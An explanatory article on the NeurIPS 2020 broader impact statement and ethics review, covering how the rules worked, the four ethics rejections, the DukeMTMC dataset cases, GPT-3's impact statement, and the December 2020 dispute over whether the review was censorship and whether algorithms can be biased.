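# The NeurIPS 2020 broader impact statement and the dispute over ethics review

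## What NeurIPS asked authors to write in 2020, and why

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the largest yearly conferences in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data. In 2020 it required every paper to include a broader impact statement, a section in which authors discussed the possible good and bad effects of their work on society. It also introduced an ethics review, in which people with expertise in ethics or policy separately assessed papers that raised ethical concerns during peer review. The ethics review led to four rejections, and in December 2020 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected to it on Twitter, setting off a long dispute. A checklist replaced the statement in 2021, while the ethics review continued. People often confuse the statement with the review, and much of the disagreement depends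 on which one a speaker means.

### How NeurIPS selects papers

Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences rather than in journals, so acceptance at a leading conference matters a lot to a career. NeurIPS is also very large. Its general chair, Hugo Larochelle (2020), reported in a *Press Statement* that more than 20,000 people registered for the 2020 meeting, held online, up from roughly 13,000 the year before.

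Four program chairs, the researchers who run paper selection for one year, had the final say on acceptance in 2020. NeurIPS's *AC & SAC Guidelines* (2020) describes the roles below them. Each reviewer, usually a researcher who also publishes in the field, read four to six submissions. An area chair, a more senior researcher, oversaw the reviews of about 20 papers and recommended decisions, and a senior area chair supervised about seven area chairs. Neither reviewers nor area chairs could see who had written a paper. Reviewers wrote their reports in July and scored each paper from 1 to 10. Authors sent one-page replies in August, and the program chairs settled the decisions with the senior area chairs in September. Reviewers mostly answered technical questions about whether the claims were correct, whether the work was new, and whether someone else could reproduce it.

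### The proposal of 2018

In March 2018, a group of computer scientists proposed using peer review to make researchers discuss harm, and NeurIPS later referred its authors to that proposal for guidance. The group was the Future of Computing Academy, a body of younger researchers within the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society. Its chair, Brent Hecht of Northwestern University, and his co-authors first published the proposal as a blog post, which is now available as a paper, *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021).

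They complained that computer scientists advertise the benefits of their work and leave out the damage. They compared this to a medical profession that wrote about what treatments cure but not about their side effects. They proposed that reviewers insist that papers and grant proposals "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Authors could do this in a section near the end of the paper, with supporting citations. Someone seeking money for robots that care for older people at home, for example, would have to discuss the effect on the more than one million home health workers in the United States, as well as the savings. The group wanted "reasonable" to be interpreted leniently at first. One possible threshold was that authors should address any relevant harm that journalists had reported at some length.

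Hecht and colleagues expected researchers to object that nobody can predict how others will use a technology. They replied that researchers already make such predictions whenever they justify a project by the good it will do, so they were only asking researchers to make the same kind of forecast honestly. They also argued that many harms are foreseeable, and wrote that the potential of driverless vehicles to disrupt the job market was obvious many years ago.

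The first reply works well against papers that are promoted for their benefits. It gives much less reason to demand a forecast from a theorist who promises none. The second relies on cases that look obvious in hindsight, and it is weakest for general methods. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, pointed out that one machine learning technique may have a wide range of applications, and that even social scientists who specialise in anticipating effects find this hard.

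Another worry was boilerplate, stock sentences that authors copy from paper to paper. Hecht's group discouraged it but thought even boilerplate would be better than papers almost never mentioning negative effects. But Prunkl and colleagues thought empty statements might do harm by giving readers a false sense of security and teaching researchers to treat ethics as a formality.

The proposal was milder towards harmful research than its reputation suggests. If a paper was likely to do more harm than good, its authors should first describe policies or further inventions that could tip the balance. If they had no such argument, Hecht and colleagues would still publish the paper. If someone kept choosing antisocial projects, Hecht and colleagues wanted the research community to hold that person to account in hiring, tenure and promotion, much as it does with plagiarists. They were stricter about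 grants, arguing that taxpayers should not fund research that hurts them. They proposed rejecting papers as a penalty for poor disclosure. In one of their examples, reviewers reject a paper on predicting illness from social media data because its authors praise early diagnosis but do not mention privacy or discrimination. Gibney (2018) was referring to this penalty in *The ethics of computer science*, which reported that researchers would have to disclose negative consequences "or risk rejection".

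Reactions were already sharp in 2018, when Axios' *Confronting demons of the computer age* described a long, combative thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where one commenter protested that engineers are not philosophers. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, told Axios that researchers needed to regain public trust by showing that they were aware of their work's effects.

### What the 2020 rule required

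NeurIPS announced its own rule in February 2020. Its *Call For Papers* (2020) required authors to include "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work". The statement had to cover the work's "ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and authors were to "take care to discuss both positive and negative outcomes". The call gave "a balanced perspective" as the reason. In a blog post quoted by Prunkl and colleagues, the organisers added that, as the field's influence on society grew, researchers needed to consider the useful products of their work and also "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure".

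The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit on content. Authors could put it on the additional pages that held the references, so writing it took time but did not reduce the space for results.

In its FAQ for authors, NeurIPS (2020) required the section even in theoretical papers, but authors could write that a broader impact discussion was not applicable if their work was "very theoretical", or so general that they foresaw no particular application. The second condition is broad enough that a faster way of training neural networks could arguably meet it, although a great many products might come to use the method. The organisers supplied a sentence for theoretical papers saying, in effect, that the work had no foreseeable societal consequence, and some partial sentences about benefits, harms and system failure for other papers. They also linked to Hecht's proposal, a guide from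 the Centre for the Governance of AI and one published example. Some of this help was boilerplate of the kind Hecht's group had discouraged.

Prunkl and colleagues compared similar efforts in other fields. University ethics boards review research on human subjects before it begins, but they look mainly at risks to participants and rarely at later uses. Some computer networking conferences review the ethics of papers that involve users or their data. Funders such as the US National Science Foundation ask about broader impacts but emphasize public benefit. NeurIPS asked nearly all authors to discuss distant effects as well as immediate ones, and harms as well as benefits.

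NeurIPS also asked for the statement after authors had finished the research, so it could influence their next project but hardly the present one. An earlier British experiment gave some reason for caution. Applicants for nanoscience grants had to list environmental, health and societal risks along with any ethical concerns. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. In interviews, these applicants said they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". NeurIPS authors, who were finishing a paper against a deadline, had less time to think about such questions than applicants with a whole project ahead of them.

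### Could a paper be rejected over its impact?

The organisers seemed to give two different answers on whether a submission could be rejected on ethical grounds. In the FAQ, they said NeurIPS could not reject a submission solely on the basis of its broader impact section, but that reviewers would check whether authors had addressed the subject adequately. In the call for papers, they reserved the right to reject a submission for "ethical considerations", whatever its scientific quality, and gave as examples work that would introduce or deepen unfair bias through its methods, data or uses, and work meant chiefly to hurt people. This clause was already public on 24 February, when Ofer (2020) quoted it alongside the statement rule in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, on the forum LessWrong.

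Both answers can be true, because the first concerns what authors wrote about their work and the second concerns the work itself. The review form asked about them separately. According to NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), question 11 asked whether the authors had adequately addressed broader impact, and reviewers could answer yes, no or only partially. Question 12 asked whether the submission raised potential ethical concerns. A yes was an ethics flag, which is how a technical reviewer reports such a concern, and reviewers were not to count it in their overall score. If the area chair agreed, reviewers with expertise in both ethics and machine learning would look at the paper. *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues, 2020), which describes a workshop at that year's conference, also counted the statement and the ethical criteria as "two new mechanisms".

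Under these rules, a paper on harmless work should not be rejected for a thin statement, and work that the ethics reviewers and program chairs found unacceptable would be rejected even if its statement was careful. Hecht's group had proposed nearly the opposite, which was to reject papers for bad disclosure and publish harmful ones that disclosed properly.

In February, Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, told VentureBeat (2020) that statements would appear only in the final versions of accepted papers, to avoid revealing authors' identities during review. Technical reviewers would judge technical merit, and a flagged paper would also need a positive assessment from the ethics reviewers. But the FAQ, as last updated in October, told authors to include the section in the submission for review. Whoever decided whether to raise an ethics flag could therefore read the authors'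 own account of possible harms first.

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who did not publish at NeurIPS, saw the problem with this. In a December 2020 blog post, *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment*, she wrote that reading the official documents was "a bit like doing a puzzle". A reviewer might see nothing wrong with a paper until a frank impact statement pointed out a danger. The reviewer might then flag the paper, the ethics reviewers might agree, and the program chairs might reject it. The organisers could still correctly say that they had not rejected it solely because of the statement, even though the statement had "handed over the matches that started the fire". An author who knew of a risk that reviewers were unlikely to spot would therefore be slightly safer leaving it out.

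Hullman described an incentive but gave no case in which this had happened. A reviewer might well notice the same danger from the method or the data. Still, separating the questions on the form does not remove the incentive, since the same person answered both. She also found it hard to tell what the organisers wanted from the statements. They mostly presented reflection as worthwhile in itself, but some of what she heard in talks and panels suggested that the statements were meant to help others judge which technologies researchers should pursue at all. An author might reasonably write differently for each purpose. In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), she wrote that authors still saw the review of impact statements as a black box.

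### The first argument on Twitter

People were arguing about the rule within days of its announcement. Synced reported the exchange in *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns*. Maria Skoularidou, a doctoral student at Cambridge, suggested on Twitter that writing about broader impacts might help authors see whether their work was worth submitting. Roger Grosse, a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto, asked her for an example of a paper that someone should not submit for that reason.

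Joseph Redmon, who created YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely admired system that quickly finds and labels objects in images, replied that he had stopped doing computer vision research. He enjoyed the work, but its military applications and threat to privacy "became impossible to ignore". Grosse answered that predicting AI's effects on society takes expertise, and that specialist researchers and organisations should do it instead of paper authors. Redmon called it "a really bad argument" to say that researchers need not think about a subject because it is hard and others can do it for them.

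Redmon's example shows that concern about impact can change what a capable researcher works on. It is a less direct answer to Grosse's question, which was about a particular paper, and Redmon had made his decision without any conference requiring a statement. VentureBeat also reported him saying that almost no facial recognition research would be published if people took its broader impact seriously. If he was right, the statement was a much bigger intervention than the organisers had described. Hecht's group, which would still have allowed harmful papers to be published, had not asked for anything like it.

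Grosse's case for leaving the subject to specialists has some merit. He told followers that the policy would "lead to trivialization of important issues", and suggested that NeurIPS's corporate sponsors should have to publish statements about their own impact. Prunkl and colleagues agreed that computer scientists usually lack the training to forecast social effects, but they also thought authors were unusually well placed to anticipate applications of their work and to identify technical limits and risks that outside specialists may miss. Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute in New York, rejected leaving the subject to specialists as "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher". She told VentureBeat that industry adopts new methods so quickly that researchers need to think beforehand about how others will use them. She sympathized with the alarm, though, because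 her own education had not given her a vocabulary for these issues either.

Redmon has since returned to AI research. His website now describes him as a research scientist at the institute Ai2, where he helps build models for environmental and humanitarian groups.

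## What authors wrote, and how four papers were rejected

NeurIPS received 9,454 submissions in 2020 and accepted 1,900, according to the blog post *My Criteria for Reviewing Papers* (2020). Only 13 papers went through the ethics review. The program chairs published a short account of how the review worked, which *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, quotes at length.

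### How a paper reached the ethics reviewers

Even when the area chair agreed with an ethics flag, the program chairs sent the paper to the ethics reviewers only if its technical reviews were strong, since a paper with weak reviews was likely to be rejected anyway. This saved work, but reviewers may have had ethical concerns about more submissions than the 13 that reached the ethics reviewers. The chairs' account doesn't give the total number of flags.

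The chairs recruited 22 ethics reviewers with expertise in fields such as AI policy, fairness and transparency, and published their names. They also appointed an ethics advisor. The programme of the AI Broader Impacts Workshop (2020) lists Iason Gabriel of DeepMind in that role. After the ethics reviewers reported, the original technical reviewers, the area chair, the senior area chair and the program chairs all helped assess the papers that NeurIPS later rejected.

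NeurIPS rejected four of the 13 papers on ethical grounds. It gave seven a conditional acceptance, which became final only after the area chair had checked the authors' changes. The chairs did not say what happened to the other two, which may have been accepted without conditions or rejected for technical reasons.

Some of the seven papers needed a thorough revision of the broader impact statement, with a clearer discussion of risks and how to reduce them. Others needed different changes, such as removing a dataset. NeurIPS had promised not to reject a submission solely because of its statement, but once a reviewer had flagged a paper, its final acceptance could depend on improving the statement.

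### Two papers that used footage of students

NeurIPS publishes meta-reviews, in which area chairs explain their decisions, alongside accepted papers. Two meta-reviews show how conditional acceptance worked. Both were for papers on person re-identification, the task of recognising the same person in images from different cameras, that used the DukeMTMC dataset. The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019) reported that the dataset consisted of more than 2 million video frames of around 2,000 students, recorded by eight cameras on the Duke University campus. Duke had since removed the dataset.

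According to NeurIPS's meta-review of *Self-paced Contrastive Learning with Hybrid Memory for Domain Adaptive Object Re-ID* (2020), one of the papers, three of the four technical reviewers leaned towards acceptance. One reviewer pointed out that a dataset the paper used had been offline for a year and that researchers should stop using it. The ethics reviewers then objected that the dataset's creators had filmed students without their consent, and that students were poorly placed to oppose surveillance by their own university. They thought another paper using the footage would help keep it in normal use. They also accepted that the authors might not have known about the problem, because so many other researchers used the data uncritically.

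The technical reviewers who had liked the paper lowered their scores to just below the acceptance threshold and cited the dataset as a reason, even though NeurIPS had told reviewers to keep ethical concerns out of their scores.

The area chair thought it would be unfair to reject the paper over the dataset alone. Duke had removed the dataset fairly recently, and papers at another leading conference that year had still used it, so the authors had needed it for comparison. The area chair instead required them to remove every result based on DukeMTMC, tell readers that nobody should use it any more, and reproduce all their findings with other data. The program chairs later confirmed that the final version met these conditions.

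The other paper, *The Dilemma of TriHard Loss and an Element-Weighted TriHard Loss* (2020), had four favourable technical reviewers. According to NeurIPS's meta-review, the ethics review took place after the authors had replied to their reviewers, so they could not use that reply to address the ethics reviewers' concerns. The paper received the same three conditions and also passed the final check. The area chair strongly recommended, but did not require, that the authors state plainly in their impact statement that surveillance is the usual goal of re-identification systems.

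Several of the ethics reviewers' comments appear word for word in both meta-reviews, which suggests that the reviewers assessed the dataset once and applied their conclusion to both papers. If so, the 13 papers raised fewer than 13 separate ethical problems. In these two cases, the main problem was something that had already happened to identifiable people, which is easier to judge than a forecast of how others might use a method.

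Jessica Hullman worried that a frank impact statement could get its authors into trouble by revealing risks that reviewers would not otherwise notice. A technical reviewer of another paper that used DukeMTMC learned of the dataset's problem from the other reviews, then held it against the authors that they had "not even mentioned" it in their impact section (NeurIPS, 2020). The omission made matters worse for them only because another reviewer already knew the dataset's history, so this was not the kind of risk that concerned Hullman.

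### The four rejections

NeurIPS rejected four papers on ethical grounds, nearly a third of those the ethics reviewers assessed. All four had strong technical reviews, so it is fairer to compare them with the 1,900 accepted papers than with all submissions. That gives about one rejection for every 475 acceptances. The rate across all submissions was about one in 2,360, but most submissions failed for other reasons and never reached ethics review.

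In their account, the program chairs did not name the four papers or explain the individual decisions. Keeping the names private may be justified, since a public rejection on ethical grounds could damage a researcher's career. But the chairs could still have described the kind of problem in each paper, as they did in general terms for the conditional acceptances. They called the review "a successful and important addition" and praised the quality of the ethics reviewers' assessments. The two meta-reviews on DukeMTMC support that view, because their objections are specific and their remedies proportionate, but they may not be typical of the reviews of the rejected papers.

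The blogger who wrote *The Ethics Board* could not tell what criteria the chairs had used. The blogger accepted that there could be legitimate reasons to reject a paper, such as a breach of professional ethics or results based on biased data, but saw "a fine line" between such cases and rejecting papers because "you don't like the outcome or the questions they ask". A commenter asked whether the criteria were transparent and added that it would be ironic if they were not. Critics later charged that the rejections were ideological, but the published figures were not enough to confirm or refute the charge.

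### The published statements

The statements are much easier to study, because NeurIPS published them with the accepted papers. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) collected them from all 1,898 papers in the proceedings. Their mean length was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138. The one example NeurIPS had given authors to follow had a 191-word statement, so they had reason to think the organisers wanted something like a short paragraph.

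About 10% of papers opted out with a statement saying, in effect, that a discussion of broader impact did not apply. To count these, Ashurst and colleagues assumed that any statement longer than 60 words was an attempt to discuss impact, and they read the 361 shorter ones individually. They found 74 of them ambiguous and counted 45 of those as opt-outs. The true share is between 7% and 11%, depending on how one classifies the ambiguous statements.

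The differences between subject areas were much larger than that uncertainty:

| Main subject area | Papers | Opt-outs | Mean length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

Theoretical papers had explicit permission to opt out, yet three quarters of them included a statement, though some were brief. The shortest statements in the collection read only "Not applicable". Among the ambiguous ones, one predicted no effects beyond those already "well understood by now", and another said that the paper's method "brings risk" without explaining how.

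Authors also disagreed about what they were supposed to discuss. Some wrote only about benefits to society, and some only about effects on their own technical field. Others considered only the next few months or discussed whether people could reproduce their results. Ashurst and colleagues suggested that some had confused the requirement with the impact sections of grant applications, in which researchers usually promote their work.

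To measure tone, Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative" and found averages of 4.6 and 3.6 per statement. Synonyms of "strength" were about twice as common as synonyms of "limitation". They acknowledged that this was a crude proxy. An author can write that a method could help hospitals, or warn of mass surveillance, without using any of the counted words. The count fits the findings of Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues, who read a sample of 300 statements and found that some authors left out negative effects, mentioned them only briefly, or asserted that there were none.

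Nanayakkara's group also sorted the statements by theme. Bias came up in 24% of them, robustness and reliability in 21%, and privacy in 19%. The environment and interpretability (whether people can understand how a system reaches its results) each appeared in 10%. Labour appeared in only 6%, even though Brent Hecht's group had used lost jobs as a leading example of a harm that researchers could foresee. Authors mostly discussed problems that machine learning researchers already studied and are best qualified to comment on.

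Two thirds of the papers in the collection had at least one author at a North American institution, and only three had an author at an African one. Authors working only in the United States wrote 182 words on average, compared with 135 for authors working only in China. Ashurst and colleagues thought attitudes to ethics might explain some of the difference in length, but so might the difficulty of writing in a second language. The collection leaves out the statements from about 7,500 rejected submissions, including the four rejected on ethical grounds.

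### The longest statement

The longest statement, at 4,337 words, appeared in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), in which Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-3. GPT-3 was a language model, a program trained to predict text, and could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples. Brown and his colleagues concentrated on harms to encourage others to study and reduce them, and said they were not assuming that the harms outweighed the benefits.

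For deliberate misuse, they borrowed a method from computer security, in which analysts identify possible threats and then estimate how likely and how damaging each one is. Their list included misinformation, spam, phishing and fraudulent student essays. To look for evidence of such misuse, they drew on their monitoring of online forums where people discuss malware and fraud. They had found plenty of talk about misuse after the release of an earlier model, GPT-2, but no successful attempts. They also consulted professional threat analysts about well-funded groups, such as those backed by governments. The analysts had seen no clear change in these groups' operations.

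Brown and colleagues also considered what would make misuse worthwhile. If a disinformation bot produced nonsense 1% of the time, its operators would still need a person to check its output, which would limit how far they could expand the operation. The researchers concluded that the threat from less skilled groups was not immediate, but that much more reliable models could change this. The rest of the statement covered bias and energy use.

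This partly answers the objection that researchers cannot predict how others will use their work. Brown and colleagues made some predictions, but they mainly reported what was happening at the time and said what would change their assessment. Few authors could have matched the effort. The paper's list of contributions names the people who analyzed threats, fairness and ethical impact. Two doctoral students writing about a new optimization method would not have had such help.

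In NeurIPS's reviews of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), one reviewer wrote that the impact section could be a great NeurIPS paper in itself, and another wanted more of it moved into the main text. The area chair noted in NeurIPS's meta-review of the paper (2020) that a large language model could attract malicious users, but found that the authors had dealt with the concern thoroughly. Being candid about the risks evidently did the authors no harm, and they had little to gain from silence because people had been discussing the misuse of such models since GPT-2.

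The paper later won one of the conference's best paper awards. In its announcement, NeurIPS (2020) listed an accurate description of broader impact among the award criteria, so a good statement could help a paper win. But the committee considered only the 30 submissions with the highest review scores, so most authors could not expect their papers to be considered.

### Time, attitudes and effects on research

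Most authors seem to have spent little time on their statements. For *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) circulated an anonymous survey through mailing lists, chat groups and social media. They received 50 responses, about 37 of them from people who had submitted a paper to NeurIPS. This sample is self-selected and tiny compared with the more than 9,000 submissions, so its percentages are only a rough guide.

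A large majority of respondents who had submitted papers spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% wrote it without help from outside their team. More than three quarters believed that the statements had not affected decisions, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. Spending an hour on the statement was therefore reasonable, and most respondents who spent less than an hour still had their papers accepted.

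Respondents' opinions ranged widely. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another valued the requirement because it "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". When Abuhamad and Rheault asked whether "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement, 56% said no. Some of them may have wanted the requirement redesigned rather than removed, since respondents generally seemed to think assessing impact mattered but were unsure who should do it. When asked what would have helped most, 92% wanted examples.

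It is much harder to tell whether writing a statement changed anyone's research. Ashurst and colleagues treated the 90% of papers without an opt-out as a sign that authors had reflected on their work, which is generous, because an author could produce a passable paragraph from the stock phrases that NeurIPS supplied. Ashurst's and Nanayakkara's groups had only the finished statements, and Abuhamad and Rheault asked mainly about the writing process and people's opinions of it. To detect an effect, a study would have to follow researchers into their next projects or compare them with similar researchers who had not written statements, and none of the three did either. The ethics review did change some research, since the two re-identification teams had to give up the Duke footage and repeat their experiments on other data.

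## The Twitter dispute of December 2020 and its arguments

The dispute over the ethics review began in early December 2020, around the time of the online conference (6 to 12 December), although NeurIPS had settled its decisions on papers in September. Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington, started it. According to the Seattle news site GeekWire, he wrote on Twitter that it was "alarming" that NeurIPS was rejecting papers because of ethics reviews. "How do we guard against ideological biases in such reviews?" he asked. He also questioned whether scientific conferences should police the ethics of technical papers. He first objected to the review that could reject a paper, and only later brought in the broader impact statement.

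### How the quarrel spread

Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on responsible AI at the consulting firm Accenture, replied that people like Domingos would not admit that they had no skill in qualitative research. "Qualitative methods have rigor," she wrote.

The argument then moved to the conference's name. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech and a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, had helped lead a campaign in 2018 to replace the old acronym, NIPS, because of its sexist and racist associations. In *Timnit Gebru was fired from Google — then the harassers arrived* (2021), Zoe Schiffer of The Verge reported that Domingos called the change a terrible idea and accused Anandkumar of bullying the board into it. Anandkumar said the research community needed to get rid of extremists like him.

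Domingos also took sides in the dispute over Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, where she had co-led the ethical AI team until 2 December. Google managers had asked her to retract a paper on the dangers of large language models, and she had objected. Gebru said Google fired her, while Jeff Dean, the company's head of AI, said she had resigned. Kahn (2020) reported in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* that by 4 December more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them Google employees, had signed a letter supporting her. On 11 December Domingos repeated Google's version and, as The Daily Dot reported, called Gebru and her defenders "deranged activists".

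Katherine Heller, the conference's diversity and inclusion chair, told Domingos that he was violating its code of conduct. Later that evening, the leaders of his former department, the Allen School, issued a statement objecting to the word "deranged" and to what they called a "Twitter flame war". They also objected to his views, saying he dismissed concerns about technology that harms marginalized groups. They added that people could disagree about how to deal with such harm and should support trying different methods. Ed Lazowska, who signed the statement, told GeekWire that Domingos was within his rights to tweet. Domingos said the school was "cowering before the Twitter mob".

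Meanwhile Anandkumar published a "block list" that included people who had liked Domingos's posts. She said it was meant to "establish accountability on social media". Some people on the list felt she had included them unfairly, and Domingos said he was contacting her employer about her behaviour. She deleted the list. By Tuesday, probably 15 December, her Twitter account was inactive, and the next day she published an apology on her blog. She said she had left Twitter for her own safety and to spare her family anxiety.

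NeurIPS responded with a statement on ethics and inclusivity that named nobody. It said it would not tolerate conduct that violated its code and could bar offenders from future events. The statement did not explain how the ethics review worked, so it did not answer Domingos's original question.

Domingos said he suffered no formal professional consequences. The abuse of Gebru went on much longer. Schiffer described months of hostile tweets and emails, some of them racist and many from anonymous accounts.

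### Was the ethics review censorship?

Domingos opposes the review because he thinks conferences should judge papers on technical merit, and because he thinks people disagree so much about ethics that reviewers who reject papers on ethical grounds will end up enforcing their own politics. He told Schiffer that each such step "sounds very innocent" but prepares the way for the next, and that whoever decides which speech is harmful can decide what others may say. Acceptance at NeurIPS matters so much to a career that a cautious young researcher might avoid contested subjects. The number of rejections would then understate the review's effect, because it would leave out the papers researchers never wrote.

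The first premise is too broad, because conferences already reject technically sound papers for other reasons. The NeurIPS 2020 call for papers allowed program chairs to reject every submission by authors who had sent the same work to two places, including submissions that were not duplicates. Few researchers would want a conference to publish a plagiarised proof, even if it were correct. According to Prunkl and colleagues, some networking conferences that review the ethics of research on users also require prior approval from a university ethics board.

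Domingos could answer that these rules concern how researchers behave, and that a conference should not punish them for what others may do with their results. That narrower premise is much more plausible. Under it, critics could still object to the Duke dataset, because its creators filmed students without consent, but NeurIPS could not reject an honestly conducted study because of its likely applications. The 2020 rule covered both kinds of case, since it mentioned "methods, applications, or data" that create or reinforce unfair bias.

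Good evidence supports the second premise, that ethical judgments are contested. Prunkl and colleagues cite several studies in which university ethics boards varied widely in their decisions, even though these boards have a fairly narrow task. In 2015, the networking conference SIGCOMM considered a paper whose authors had measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people without telling them. After long debates, the committee published the paper with a statement at the top about its ethical problems. The committee members had clearly taken the ethics seriously, but the field had not agreed on the rules.

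"Unfair bias" is also hard to define. For example, software that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime can be judged by at least two definitions of fairness. One requires that people with the same risk score reoffend at the same rate in every group. Another requires that people who reoffend have the same average score in every group, and likewise people who do not. Researchers have proved that, except in trivial cases, no system can satisfy both. An ethics reviewer who calls such a system unfair may therefore be choosing between two reasonable standards. Chowdhury was right that qualitative methods can be rigorous, but a reviewer cannot decide which standard to prefer by rigour alone.

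Still, disagreement about ethics does not show that the 2020 reviewers decided by ideology. An ethics flag needed an area chair's agreement and the program chairs made the final decision, so no single reviewer could reject a paper on ethical grounds. This protected authors from one eccentric or partisan reviewer, but much less so if most of the people involved shared the same politics, which was Domingos's worry.

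No one can settle the matter without knowing why NeurIPS rejected the four papers. Lance Fortnow, the computer scientist who wrote *The Ethics Board*, did not object to ethical oversight itself. In 2014 he had proposed an ethics board for theoretical computer science, mainly to deal with plagiarism and disputes over credit. His point that outsiders could not know the criteria counts against Domingos as well as the program chairs, because Domingos had no evidence that any of the four rejections was ideological.

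Later evidence makes the charge somewhat less likely to be true. NeurIPS (2022) reported that concerns about datasets in its 2022 ethics review included consent, privacy and the collection of data from websites. People of very different politics can object to using someone's data without permission. But the 2022 review covered different papers, so it can't show what happened in 2020.

"Censorship" is also a strong word for what NeurIPS could do. Rejection was a serious penalty because it took away a publication that might help authors get a job. But the 2020 call allowed authors to post their papers online before or during review, so anyone could still read a rejected paper that had been posted.

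### Domingos's essays and the record

Domingos developed his case in two magazine essays. The first, *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (2020), appeared in The Spectator soon after the conference. He wrote that NeurIPS had required most papers to include a broader impact statement and "to be subject to review by an ethics board". NeurIPS required the statement of all papers, so he slightly understated that requirement. His claim about ethics review is misleading, because readers could easily think that the ethics reviewers had assessed most of the submissions, when they had assessed only 13 papers.

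He also complained that every paper on speeding up an algorithm now needed a section on its social benefits and harms. This was true but incomplete, because he did not mention the opt-out, which many papers on optimization, the area closest to his example, had used.

When Pedro Domingos quoted the rule on ethical rejections, he cut the words "ethical considerations" and stopped before the part about work whose main purpose is to cause harm or injury, so the rule seems to be only about bias. He quoted it more fully in his second essay, *Beating Back Cancel Culture*, published by Quillette in January 2021, and called the part about harm less controversial. But he described the policy as a "fairly obvious use of ideological litmus tests" without discussing any of the rejected papers.

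Much of the Quillette essay is advice on winning such disputes, including mocking opponents and goading them into overreaching. Domingos wrote that he had "no doubt" that an ultimatum from Anandkumar's employer had made her apologise, but gave no evidence of one. He thought pressuring her through her employer was legitimate because he was objecting to bullying, whereas his opponents wanted to punish people for their views. The distinction is reasonable in principle, and publishing a list of people who had liked some tweets was hard to defend. But the Allen School had objected to his conduct as well as his views, so the distinction does not separate the two sides as clearly as he suggested.

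### Can an algorithm be biased?

The Spectator essay opens with the broader claim that algorithms are "mathematically incapable of bias". If this were true, the NeurIPS rule on unfair bias would make little sense. Domingos argued that a machine learning algorithm is essentially a complicated formula that contains no knowledge of race or gender and can no more be racist than y = ax + b. He accepted that data and the people who work with it can be biased.

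The statistician Andrew Gelman answered on his blog, in *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made*. His main point was that if x is biased, then ax + b will be biased too. Suppose a formula predicts crime from a person's number of arrests, x, and the police arrest people in one neighbourhood more often for the same behaviour. If someone there would have had t arrests under equal policing but has e extra, the formula gives a(t + e) + b, which is too high by a × e, even though it contains no term for the neighbourhood. Subtracting e from x first would correct the score, but people rarely know how large such a bias is.

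Part of the disagreement is about the word "algorithm". As a commenter on Gelman's post explained, it can mean the general procedure by which a computer learns from data, or the trained system that this procedure produces. Domingos's claim is most plausible for the general procedure. But a bank or a court uses the trained system, in which the computer has chosen the coefficients a and b to fit the data. Bias in the data can therefore affect the formula itself as well as the numbers people put into it.

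Domingos also argued that "debiasing" an algorithm actually adds bias. If a credit card company must accept equal numbers of men and women, he wrote, it may have to turn down better-qualified applicants. Gelman agreed in part, saying that bias depends on the setting and that trying to remove it can make a system worse. But he thought Domingos had far too much confidence in existing systems, which people had already shaped through their own choices and politics. Requiring equal numbers is also only one kind of correction. Correcting arrest figures for uneven policing, for example, is meant to make predictions more accurate and need not produce equal scores.

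A better argument for Domingos's position is that even a biased algorithm may be fairer than the people it replaces. He cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on the advantages of algorithms over human judgment. Nathan Colaner, who taught AI ethics at Seattle University, told GeekWire that there was no legitimate debate about whether algorithms are neutral, but that it was still unclear whether human or algorithmic bias is worse. That uncertainty is a good reason to compare an algorithm with the human decisions it would replace before condemning it. The NeurIPS rule still had a purpose, because it explicitly covered data, and Domingos had accepted that data can be biased.

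### The case for examining harms before publication

Supporters of the new rules thought researchers should have begun examining the effects of their work much earlier, because machine learning already affected the public and laws often take years to catch up with new technology. Prunkl and colleagues argued that researchers who think about harms early can look for ways to prevent them or change the direction of their research, while governments gain time to respond. If many authors name the same risk, policymakers also learn that experts agree about it.

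Waiting until after publication also has a drawback. Prunkl and colleagues describe a 2014 study in the journal *PNAS* of how emotions spread through social networks. The journal added a note of concern after pressure from other researchers, but by then the experiment was over and the study was already published. A conference that reviews ethics before acceptance can at least ask for changes, but it can't protect people from an experiment that researchers have already run.

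Jack Poulson, founder of the watchdog group Tech Inquiry, saw "a lot of value even in getting people to think about these things", according to a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. His argument supports the impact statement better than the ethics review, because researchers can think about harm without any threat of rejection. Supporters of the review must also argue that some work is bad enough for a conference to refuse it. That is easy to accept for data collected without consent, but harder for a general method with many possible uses.

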